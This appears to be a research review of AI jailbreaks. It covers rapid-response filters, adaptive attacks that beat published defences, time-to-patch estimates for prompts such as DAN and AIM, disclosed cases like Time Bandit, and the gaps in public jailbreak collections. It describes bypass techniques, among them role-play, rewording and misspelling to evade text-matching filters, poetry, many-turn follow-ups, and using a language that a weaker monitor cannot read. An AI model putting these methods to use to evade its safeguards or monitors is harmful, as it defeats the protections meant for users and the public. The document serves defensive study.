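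The system can't prevent the first use of a jailbreak because it starts from a harmful answer that the model has already given. It also tries exploits on Mistral, a small open model that is easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT or Claude, so some of what it finds may not work on the product the developer is protecting. Piet and colleagues suggest using the system to alert staff to new kinds of jailbreak, which the staff could then add to the detector's training data. A developer could also run the last step on a prompt from a forum, without waiting for a customer to use it.

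### Turning one example into a thousand

A developer that reads forums may find only one copy of a new jailbreak, which isn't much to train on. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a language model could supply the missing training examples by writing imitations. They observed that even the best defences at the time had been broken within hours of release, and proposed that developers accept this, watch for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly.

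The researchers used six jailbreak methods from published research, including Crescendo. For each method, they took one successful example and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations that made other harmful requests. They trained a filter on these imitations and a set of harmless requests. The filter checks each request before it reaches the main model.

They tested the filter on new attacks that used the same six methods and on unfamiliar variants of those methods. One method, for example, hides the request in a code, and its variant used a different code. On average across GPT-4o and two small open models, the filter reduced the attack success rate (ASR) more than 240-fold for attacks using the same methods and more than 15-fold for the variants. Reductions of this size would lower a 48% success rate to 0.2%, or to 3.2% for a variant.

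Much of this improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, the two kinds of attack succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 imitations per method. The quality of the model writing the imitations mattered less, though replacing the weakest model with the strongest still cut the success rate by about 40%.

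Peng and colleagues compared this filter with four other defences. One had a language model write text patterns to block, much as an email filter blocks certain phrases. It also reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after a single example, but it was much less effective against the variants. This is a serious weakness because other users constantly reword posted jailbreaks.

The filter hardly increased the number of harmless requests that the system refused. However, the harmless requests in both training and testing came from WildChat, and the researchers used a version from which software had removed inappropriate content. The test therefore probably contained few harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer asking why a security test fails. Those are the requests a new filter is most likely to block by mistake.

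The study also used laboratory attacks rather than forum posts. The typical forum jailbreak of 2023, a block of text with a question at the end, may well be easier to imitate than Crescendo. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would see that the old version had stopped working and look for one that got past the new filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the system worked might be able to design around it.

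Even a good filter helps only if the developer learns about the jailbreak in time. Timely discovery is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use the same methods as malicious users. It is also more likely if people first try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, because the developer may then notice it before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

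Whether a quick fix works also depends on the type of harm. Blocking a jailbreak the next day is too late if an attacker needs only one answer, but it may be enough if they need help for weeks, as Anthropic expects for biological weapons. Similarly, OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects serious cyberattacks to require dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a harmful answer only after sending it to the user, an assumption that is now partly out of date. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI introduced classifiers that can pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether to block it. Such a system may stop a new jailbreak the first time someone uses it, and the developer can still train on the attempt.

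### Public jailbreaks as a test

Developers also use posted jailbreaks to test whether a model resists them. In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) reported four tests of what it called known jailbreaks. One test added publicly known jailbreaks to requests the model should refuse. The others used jailbreaks found in ChatGPT traffic, jailbreaks written by human testers, and StrongReject, an academic collection of common attacks. OpenAI reported that o1 did significantly better than the older GPT-4o.

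Tests like these are cheap, and a developer can repeat them exactly on each new model. They also become easy quite quickly. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from 2025, has results for the human testers' jailbreaks and StrongReject but not for the test based on public jailbreaks:

| Test | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from human testers | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| StrongReject | 97% | 97% | 96% |

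The figures are the percentages of answers that were not unsafe. When every model scores at least 96%, the test can no longer show which one is safest, and a better model can score only slightly higher.

High scores on public jailbreaks are also hard to interpret because developers train on the same prompts. OpenAI was already adding jailbreaks from Twitter to its training data in ChatGPT's first months. A model may have learned to resist the general method, or only to recognise a few hundred famous prompts. A fixed test can't distinguish between these unless the developer keeps some of the prompts out of training, which is difficult when people have copied them all over the internet.

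Old jailbreaks are still useful for regression testing, which means checking that a fixed problem hasn't come back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods remain blocked in GPT-6 Astra. A failure is clearly a problem, since anyone could find and use the prompt, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

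*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that fixed tests can be misleading. The researchers, most of whom worked at AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had stopped almost all attacks in their original tests, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adapted attacks.

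Some of the 12 defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as a web page. All the attacks followed the same general process of trying something, seeing how close it came to working, and changing it. Software did this in some tests, and in others people did it in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

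One jailbreak defence adds a protective instruction to each request. Its designers chose the wording by testing it against earlier attacks, much as a developer might test against a collection of forum posts. Nasr and colleagues got past it 98% of the time. Against two prompt injection defences, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but software that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

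People did even better, eventually beating every defence in the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used for the competition, while the fixed attacks beat none. The researchers add that skilled people still regularly find attacks where automated methods fail, and that these attacks often turn up on social media. This is a reason to pay attention to the people who write jailbreaks, not only to the prompts they have already posted.

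A success rate above 90% does not mean that an ordinary user would succeed that often. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. Some of their methods also require access to the model's internal workings, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have. They tested each defence alone, whereas a large developer combines several and bans accounts that keep triggering them.

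The defences also stayed the same while the attackers adapted. A developer using rapid response would retrain its filter after the first successful attacks, and the attackers would have to adapt again. Neither Piet and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues claim that a detector trained once will stay effective for long. The result from Nasr and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence against testing a safeguard on old jailbreaks and leaving it alone after a good score than against continually updating it.

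### How OpenAI's tests changed in 2026

Developers and researchers increasingly use both fixed prompts and adversarial testing. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) mentions evaluation platforms that combine the two, but describes vulnerability to jailbreaks as a persistent problem.

OpenAI's system cards from 2026 rely much less on public jailbreaks than the o1 card did. The main jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 used attackers that adapted to the model's answers over a conversation, with strategies taken from OpenAI's internal testing. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as its recent predecessors, but OpenAI described the results as a rough guide because it was still changing the test. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces the attack,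 fixes the weakness and tests it again.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the launch, according to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's system card. The testers had much more information and access than an ordinary user. OpenAI could fix what they found after each round, but they got through again in the next one.

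OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) brought back a fixed test of "known jailbreaks", but the prompts no longer come from the public. OpenAI had AI models, including an automated attacker called GPT-Red, write prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This partly solves the problem with public prompts, since Astra can't have learned that attacker's prompts in training. OpenAI may still include forum posts in its regression tests, but the card does not report a separate score for them.

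Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this fixed test and on another in which the attackers could adapt. The fixed test exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI's attackers wrote its prompts specifically to beat the older models, which were therefore bound to do badly, as OpenAI points out. The adaptive test is fairer and closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommended. Its attackers were also quite different from those OpenAI had trained Astra against, though they were still OpenAI's own.

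In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, somebody who tried 20 jailbreaks would have an 83% chance of getting at least one past Astra. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts aren't independent and a model that resists one jailbreak will often resist similar ones. The tests also leave out the classifiers and account bans that OpenAI uses in its products to try to stop attackers who keep trying.

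## How long does a jailbreak keep working after it is posted?

The best-known ChatGPT jailbreaks of 2023 probably kept working on GPT-3.5 for months. No published study appears to have measured how long jailbreaks keep working on current models, and reports of individual jailbreaks rarely give both the date of the first post and the date of the fix.

The answer also depends on which start and end dates are used. Suppose a customer discovers on 1 March how to get the tomato soup recipe out of the food company's chatbot. She tells nobody until 10 March, when she posts the exploit on Reddit. The company blocks it on 20 March, but readers get it working again by changing a few words, and the company doesn't block these simple variants until 15 May. The time to patch, which runs from the first public post to the developer's fix, is 10 days. But the customer could use her original exploit for 19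 days, and readers willing to edit it could get the recipe for 66 days.

Four dates are hard to establish: when a jailbreak was discovered, when it was first posted, when the developer fixed it, and when its variants stopped working. Often only the discoverer knows the first date. The earliest post researchers can find may not be the first, since a prompt can circulate on a closed server before it reaches an open site. Developers rarely announce a fix, and nobody learns when the variants stop working unless somebody keeps trying them.

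### The 240-day figure

Shen and colleagues identified five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and wrote that the earliest had "persisted online for over 240 days". This figure measures how long the prompt stayed online, not how long OpenAI took to fix it. A Reddit post stays up until somebody removes it, whether or not the jailbreak in it still works.

The success rates come from versions of the two models that OpenAI had frozen in March 2023, so they don't show that the prompt worked throughout those 240 days either. When the researchers tried a November version of GPT-3.5, the prompts that had worked best before were among those that failed.

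The lifespans of the prompt clusters have the same limitation. The large clusters spread over 208 days on average, and the small ones over 42. Shen and colleagues plausibly suggest that people share and adapt a prompt for longer when it works, but people can also keep posting a prompt after it has stopped working, especially if they never test it.

### Three versions of GPT-3.5

Running the same prompts on successive versions of a model gives better evidence. OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-3.5 available to programmers, and Shen and colleagues tested three of them. These are the attack success rates (ASR):

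| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Smaller clusters, average | Smaller clusters, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Success rates hardly changed between March and June. By November, 39 of the 55 prompts from the large clusters succeeded less than 10% of the time.

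These results put limits on the time to patch. The earliest prompt in the "Basic" cluster, which contains the original DAN, dates from 8 January 2023. Suppose that it worked on the June version and failed on the November one:

8 January to 13 June = 156 days

8 January to 6 November = 302 days

The fix then came between 156 and 302 days after the first known post. The range is wide because the researchers had no model version from the 146 days in between. It depends on an assumption about one prompt, since the published results are mostly averages. Some wordings may have stopped working earlier. In May 2023, Liu and colleagues already thought OpenAI was blocking the older versions of DAN.

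The same test gives a much lower range for a newer prompt. The newest large cluster first appeared on 16 August 2023. If a prompt posted that day failed on the November version, the fix took at most 82 days, and the prompt may never have worked on the newer model. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks in general. If so, DAN's time to patch was long mainly because people had posted it early in the year, and it is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI reacted to any single post.

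The range for DAN may be narrower. The last new prompt in the "Basic" cluster dates from 11 October 2023, and Shen and colleagues think people may have stopped sharing these prompts because OpenAI kept patching them. If so, the fix came no later than about day 276. But users may instead have moved on to newer prompts.

Other jailbreaks lost much less of their effect. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested hand-written jailbreaks on the same three versions and found success rates of 77.2% in March, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. Differences in the prompts, the questions and how answers were judged probably explain most of the gap between this decline and the drop to 10%. Even in JailbreakHub, three of the 129 prompts from smaller clusters still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT.

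### One jailbreak on two models

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, followed a single jailbreak called AIM, which asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. It had the most votes of any prompt on JailbreakChat. The researchers wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, asked each with and without AIM, and labelled the answers by hand. These are the shares that each model answered:

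| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

Part of the drop on GPT-4 came from the model refusing more often overall, since it also answered fewer questions asked without a jailbreak. But AIM became less effective as well, raising the share of questions answered by 57 percentage points in March and only 26 in June.

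On GPT-3.5, AIM worked almost as well in June as in March, although the prompt, the developer and the period were the same as for GPT-4. A time to patch is therefore only meaningful for a particular jailbreak on a particular model. Someone who read that OpenAI had dealt with AIM on GPT-4 could have switched to GPT-3.5 and kept using it.

By June, OpenAI had cut AIM's success rate on GPT-4 by at least half, but the rate was still at least 10%, and a user who got a refusal could try again. JailbreakHub's cluster of prompts like AIM begins on 11 March 2023, so the time to patch was about three months at most if halving the success rate counts as a fix, and longer if a fix requires a rate below 10%.

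### What fixed versions hide

Researchers like to test fixed versions of a model because they can repeat the test months later, but most people used ChatGPT through its website or app. There, OpenAI could add classifiers, change the standing instructions or ban accounts at any time without releasing a new version of the model.

The range of 156 to 302 days therefore applies to the model that programmers could access directly, and the figure for the app could lie outside it. OpenAI might have blocked a prompt in the app in April while the June model, accessed directly, still answered it. The app might also have kept answering a prompt that the June model refused, because a product doesn't necessarily switch to a new model on the date in the model's name. A programmer who kept using the March version would have had a working jailbreak long after OpenAI had fixed the newer version.

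*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) reports getting harmful answers from Google's Gemini through the API on 14 February 2024. A week later, the online version blocked some of the same attacks, along with some requests it had no reason to refuse. The researchers suspected that Google's staff had noticed the problem. But the two tests used different products, so the online version may have blocked those attacks all along.

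Frequent testing would narrow the range. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks, which can date a sudden fix to within 14 days. On GPT-3.5, all but one of the attacks became less successful over time, while the results for GPT-4 were more stable. The GPT-3.5 results kept changing slightly even after OpenAI had settled on one named version. The researchers suspected that the company was still adjusting it, but such small changes could also be due to chance. The test measured how existing attacks declined, but not how long each one had been public.

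### Did the fix block the text or the technique?

A developer can block the wording of a posted jailbreak or make the model resist the idea behind it. The November version of GPT-3.5 seems to have relied heavily on blocking the wording. When Shen and colleagues attached the blocked prompts to a harmless question, "what is the result of 1 + 1", the model refused to answer. It also answered 41.6% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, but only 10.3% with one from the large clusters.

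The researchers then reworded the prompts without changing the underlying idea. They had software translate them into Chinese and back, asked a language model to rephrase them using two different instructions, and added random typing errors. These are the results on the November version:

| Change to the prompt | Average ASR | ASR of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translation and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
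| Rephrasing, first instruction | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| Rephrasing, second instruction | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| Errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

Misspelling 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The misspellings added nothing to the prompt's argument, so the original had failed largely because the safeguard recognised its text.

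The averages show a smaller effect. If OpenAI had blocked only exact copies, almost any change should have brought the average back to its June level of about 67%, but it never rose above 39%. The safeguard may have blocked near-copies too, or the model may also have become better at resisting the technique. Errors can also make a prompt harder for the model to follow, which might be why the average was lower with 10% of the words changed than with 5%.

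OpenAI's fix was still easy to get around in November 2023. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to find one that worked better than the original prompt, and four or fewer for the best prompts. DAN would no longer have worked for a novice who pasted it from a website, but a few minutes of editing could often have made it work again.

*All in How You Ask for It* supports this interpretation. The study tested both hand-written jailbreaks and a method that creates a new prompt for each request. A safeguard that recognises old texts would not match these new prompts, and the method's success rate stayed above 80% on all three versions of GPT-3.5.

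Blocking the posted text first can still be sensible. Most public jailbreaks of 2023 relied on role-play, and a safeguard that blocked all role-play would also block harmless requests, such as asking the chatbot to play a pirate. Blocking only the posted text interferes less with ordinary use and stops everyone who copies the prompt without editing it. The developer then has to find out whether simple variants still work, which the number of days to the first fix doesn't show.

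### Cases with known dates

News reports and security notices give dates for a few later cases, though the dates often measure something other than the time to patch.

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to 4chan and a Telegram channel whose members were using Designer, Microsoft's image generator. Members of the channel shared prompts with each other, according to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*. Microsoft then added protections to Designer, including stronger filtering of text prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Much of the evidence that the changes worked came from users. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a complaint that requests for celebrities now produced generic women. Microsoft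 acted within days of the publicity, but the prompts may have circulated for much longer before that.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it the same day, about four hours later according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. OpenAI later patched the jailbreak.

The same month, he published "Godmode", a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT with a user's own instructions built in. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* reports that it lasted only a few hours. According to BGR, OpenAI confirmed that it had acted because of a policy violation. This was fast, but Godmode was unusually easy to find and remove because it was on OpenAI's own site and had spread widely on X. The removal took down one public copy, but it doesn't show whether the instructions still worked elsewhere.

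In another case, the developer learned of the jailbreak before the public did. David Kuszmar, a security researcher, found a jailbreak called Time Bandit, which confuses ChatGPT about what year it is. SC Media dates the discovery to November 2024. OpenAI and several US authorities did not listen to him at first, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. He then went through CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of security flaws to the companies responsible. CERT/CC's notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), reports that ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt, stated that it broke the rules, and then answered it anyway. OpenAI had "mitigated" the flaw by the time CERT/CC published the notice. The time from publication to patch may therefore have been zero, even though the jailbreak had existed for more than two months.

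Kuszmar also reported one of the two jailbreaks described in CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Both worked on products from several companies with almost the same wording. CERT/CC told most of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the notice on 25 April. According to the notice, companies had altered their services, but only DeepSeek, of the seven listed, had sent a statement, so it is unclear which company fixed what, or when. DeepSeek considered the problem an ordinary jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protection.

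Later that year, a team from DEXAI and two Italian universities published a technique that puts the forbidden request into a poem. IBTimes UK's *Adversarial Poetry* reports that it worked on nearly every major chatbot in early tests. Blocking one poem would do little to stop the technique, because anyone can write another.

| Case | First known public date | Known response | Time to patch | Source |
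|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image prompts for Microsoft Designer | Unknown; images spread in the week before 29 January 2024 | Changed by 29 January 2024 | Unknown | SiliconANGLE, 404 Media |
| Pliny's GPT-4o prompt | 13 May 2024 | Patched, date unknown | Unknown | VentureBeat |
| "Godmode" custom GPT | May 2024 | Removed within hours | Hours, for that copy only | Tom's Hardware |
| Time Bandit | 30 January 2025 | Mitigated by 30 January 2025, 45 days after CERT/CC's record of telling OpenAI | Possibly zero | CERT/CC |
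| Two jailbreaks of several chatbots | 25 April 2025 | Some services changed by 29 April 2025 | Unknown for each company | CERT/CC |
| Poetry technique | 19 November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | IBTimes UK |

The clearest dates from 2026 are for Fable 5, which returned with a new classifier 19 days after the export control order. However, that fix followed a private report rather than a public post.

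Godmode is the only case with a reasonably clear interval between a public post and a response, and the response was to remove it. The cases are also a poor sample. They became known because journalists or a security centre took an interest, and developers have the most reason to act quickly on a jailbreak in the news. An ordinary prompt on a small Discord server may keep working for much longer.

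Reports that a jailbreak has been "patched" can also be based on weak evidence. SecurityWeek could not reproduce some ChatGPT-4o jailbreaks that a researcher named Figueroa had disclosed, and inferred that OpenAI had fixed them. That is a reasonable guess, but a jailbreak that works only some of the time can fail several times in a row without having been patched.

A jailbreak that one company has blocked can still work on another company's latest model. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Kela found that "Grandma", an already well-known jailbreak that has the model play a grandmother, worked on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL.

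### What is known about current models

Research on current models has not filled this gap. *From Models to Services*, a survey from November 2026, still cites the 1,405 prompts of JailbreakHub as its example of jailbreaks collected in the wild.

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, came closest to a newer measurement. They built software to monitor Reddit, Discord, X and GitHub, collected 198 attacks between January and May 2025, and tried them on nine commercial models. In some model families, the more capable models were also more vulnerable. But the test can't show how quickly developers fixed anything, because an attack that failed may have stopped working before the test or may never have worked. To tell which, the researchers would have had to test each attack on the day it was posted and again later. They describe their dataset as longitudinal, meaning that it follows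 attacks over time, but their published analysis covers only a single point in time.

Other researchers have compared versions of a model without following particular posts. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. It counted an answer as a success only if it was concrete and complete. This standard is sensible because some methods change the request so much that the model answers a different question.

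Newer versions of a model are not always harder to jailbreak. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's open model Gemma with attack software that evolves its prompts. From oldest to newest, the success rates were 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%, so the third generation was easier to jailbreak than the two before it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar result in models that people use now. Its automated attacks drew 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from the later Fable 5.1, even though the researchers tried half as many families of attack on the newer model.

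These results show that a fix in one version may not last into the next, so a jailbreak could have more than one time-to-patch figure. Neither result shows that an old forum prompt started working again.

Industry benchmarks don't yet show whether jailbreaks are becoming less effective. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026 by a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier edition. The models, prompts, attacks and judging software all changed between the editions, and the consortium warns against treating the difference as evidence of safer models. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers with the attacks than without them, much as GPT-3.5 had in November 2023.

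Research on ordinary software security shows how one could properly measure how long a jailbreak keeps working. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes to Linux took to reach Android, which is built on it. For the monthly releases of Android's core, the median delay was 21.5 days. After 30 days, 39.3% of the cases were still unpatched, after 90 days 8.5%, and after 180 days none. Reporting the share still unpatched includes the slow cases, whereas an average of completed fixes would leave out every flaw that was still open.

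It is easier to measure how long a software exploit keeps working, because the fix has a date and a given release either contains it or doesn't. For jailbreaks, researchers would have to choose a threshold for failure, such as a success rate no higher than the rate without a jailbreak. They would need to collect prompts on the day of posting and test them regularly on the live product, along with reworded copies to see when simple variants fail. Putting a harmless question in the same prompt would show whether the product was rejecting the jailbreak text itself. Outsiders who ran these tests might lose their accounts for breaking the usage policy. A developer could run them far more easily, since it knows when it changed its safeguards, and it could publish the median time until jailbreaks stopped working without revealing the prompts.

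For now, people who need a figure have to assume one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep risk low. Its imaginary developer trains on jailbreaks that people report online and updates its models every 24 hours. To test its patches, the developer gives testers edited variants of jailbreaks it has already patched, which measures more than whether the original text fails. The argument also requires the developer to notice rising risk and control it within a month. The paper describes that month as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need.

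## Which attacks do public posts fail to show?

Figures for how long jailbreaks last cover only those that somebody posted or reported. People keep other jailbreaks to themselves or share them with only a few others, and these may work better than the posted ones or serve a different purpose. Nobody can count attacks that never leave a private chat, but researchers have measured some of the ways posts are unrepresentative.

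### Prompts that people ask each other not to share

Shen and colleagues named one of the large prompt clusters in JailbreakHub "Anarchy". It began on Discord on 3 April 2023 and took 109 days to reach prompt websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord comments asking people to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

By these dates, a developer who read only Reddit would have first seen the cluster on about 23 August. The last new prompt in it appeared on 9 September, so the developer would have learned of it about 17 days before people stopped posting new versions.

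Shen and colleagues could observe this case only because they had found the Discord servers in a public directory and somebody eventually ignored the request for secrecy. A collection like theirs can't include prompts that a group successfully keeps private, so the typical delay for secret prompts could be much longer than 142 days.

### Where the developer looks

On average, clusters of jailbreak prompts reached websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. This pattern weakened later in 2023, when more clusters turned up on websites. Two of the 11 large clusters appeared only on the website FlowGPT, so a developer who watched only forums would have missed them.

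Small clusters are easier for a developer to miss because they appeared in fewer places. On average, a small cluster appeared in two of the 14 sources and came from two accounts, while a large one appeared in seven sources and came from 24 accounts.

Later figures depend just as much on where researchers looked. Of the 198 attacks that Gasmi and colleagues collected in early 2025, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums. They did not search prompt websites, which had supplied more than a third of JailbreakHub. They monitored X, where Pliny announces his jailbreaks, but it apparently contributed nothing, since the other four shares add up to 100%. On Reddit, they watched r/ChatGPT and two other general forums but not r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which was still open at the time.

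The methods people discuss also differ by site. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied how people make sexual images of real people without their consent. Users of the 4chan thread it examined often discussed jailbroken general-purpose models, while Reddit users often shared commercial tools made for the purpose. A company looking on Reddit for this kind of misuse of its image generator could therefore mostly find other companies' products. JailbreakHub didn't cover 4chan.

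### What a developer who watched only Reddit would have caught

Developers have good reason to read popular prompts first. In JailbreakHub, 37 of the 55 prompts tested from the large clusters (67%) had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% on GPT-3.5, compared with 50 of the 129 sampled from the smaller clusters (39%).

But 16 of those 129 little-known prompts had an ASR above 95%. Eight came from Discord, six from websites and two from Reddit, so a developer who read every post on Reddit but no other source would have missed 14 of them.

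Reddit supplied about 30% of all the jailbreaks in the collection, so one might expect five of the 16 to come from there. The shortfall could be chance, since a random draw of 16 prompts from the whole collection would include two or fewer from Reddit about one time in ten. The developer might also have seen near-copies of some of the other 14 prompts on Reddit, because small clusters often appeared in more than one place.

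The three little-known prompts that outlasted the popular ones on GPT-3.5 in November 2023 also came from Discord and FlowGPT. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI had dealt with the jailbreaks it had seen most often.

Some methods of rating jailbreaks make this problem worse. Gasmi and colleagues scored each attack out of 100 for potential harm, sophistication and how widely people had adopted it, and gave each score a weight of 0.33. An attack with the highest possible harm and sophistication that nobody had yet adopted would get:

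0.33 × 100 + 0.33 × 100 + 0.33 × 0 = 66

Gasmi and colleagues found no attacks in their "high risk" category, which starts at a score of 67, and took this as a sign that truly severe threats are rare in community forums. They may be right, since the highest score was only 47. But no attack could reach 67 until people had begun to share it, however dangerous it was, so the scale would have missed a new or secret threat.

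### The models people target

About 90% of FlowGPT's jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5, and only about 7% targeted models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as Google's PaLM 2 and models based on Meta's LLaMA. This probably reflects what most people were using, since the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5.

The best of the prompts written for ChatGPT also had an attack success rate of 91% on PaLM 2, but few people were looking for weaknesses specific to PaLM 2.

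Developers also learn little about what a more resistant model can withstand from jailbreaks written for a model that is easy to jailbreak. Someone who wants an answer from GPT-3.5 has no reason to keep improving a prompt that already works on it. In June 2023, for example, the AIM prompt still worked on GPT-3.5 but usually failed on GPT-4, and few people posting on FlowGPT were doing the extra work needed to make it reliable on GPT-4.

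### What people want from a jailbreak

There is little evidence on how many posted jailbreaks are for sexual content and how many are for weapons or hacking. The most useful figure comes from Piet and colleagues, who discarded a set of FlowGPT stories, most of them explicit, that made up 39% of their deduplicated copy of JailbreakHub. This figure describes only one website, and Reddit and Discord may have been quite different.

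Counting jailbreaks by subject is also difficult in principle, because a universal exploit has no subject until a reader adds a payload.

Surveys are a more direct source on motives, but some respondents to *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* said they wanted "specific information", which could mean anything from medical advice to explosives. About a quarter of the respondents who had jailbroken a chatbot were women, whereas nearly all the enthusiasts Inie and colleagues interviewed were men. This is weak evidence that people who post about jailbreaks differ from people who only use them.

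What people post about can also differ from what they do. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examined subreddits for people who treat chatbots as friends or partners. Sexual content was the main subject of less than 8% of the posts about relationships with a bot, while companionship and romance each accounted for about six times as many. The study suggests that forum rules might suppress sexual posts, or that users might not want to discuss sex with strangers. People who jailbreak models have similar reasons to be selective about what they post, and someone who wanted help with a weapon would have even more reason to keep quiet.

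Davies describes how this selection misleads readers. A developer publishes tests in which a new model looks very robust, and people soon post toxic answers from it on Twitter. Both can be accurate, because developers guard some subjects more heavily than others, but a reader who sees only the posts will underestimate how hard it is to break the model on the heavily guarded subjects.

### What the collection methods leave out

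Collections can miss jailbreaks that people post openly. Shen and colleagues identified most of theirs by tags and keywords. On AIPRM, they counted a prompt as a jailbreak only if the word "jailbreak" appeared in its title, description or text, and 25 of 3,930 prompts qualified. They could have missed a jailbreak presented as a writing aid. Their collection also contains 13,735 supposedly ordinary prompts. If 1% of those were unlabelled jailbreaks, the number of jailbreaks would rise by 137, or about a tenth.

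Shen and colleagues also collected Reddit posts but not the replies, so they would have missed any improved version that someone posted in a reply. On Discord, they used only the channels for collecting prompts. Gasmi and colleagues first filtered posts with a list of 127 terms from security research, which made them less likely to include posts by hobbyists who don't write like security researchers.

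Language is another gap, because both studies used English tags and search terms. Gasmi and colleagues translated attacks into Arabic, French, Russian and Chinese to test whether this made them more effective, but that doesn't show what people post in those languages. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, explains that such attacks could matter because a capable model may understand a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. An attacker could then get past the monitor by using that language.

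Attacks that unfold over a long conversation are hard to collect because there may be no single text to copy. Even a collection of single prompts can fail to show how much an attacker gets from one, since the attacker can keep asking questions after the first answer. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, tested this on 15 models with four automatic attack methods. After a jailbreak succeeded, they asked related follow-up questions without another jailbreak, and the models answered an average of 53% to 65% of them, depending on the method. When the researchers changed the subject instead, the models answered a further 9% to 12% of the test questions, which they had not answered in the first round.

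Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and most were small open ones. Claude 3 Sonnet, the only closed model, answered between 10% and 18% of the related follow-ups. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

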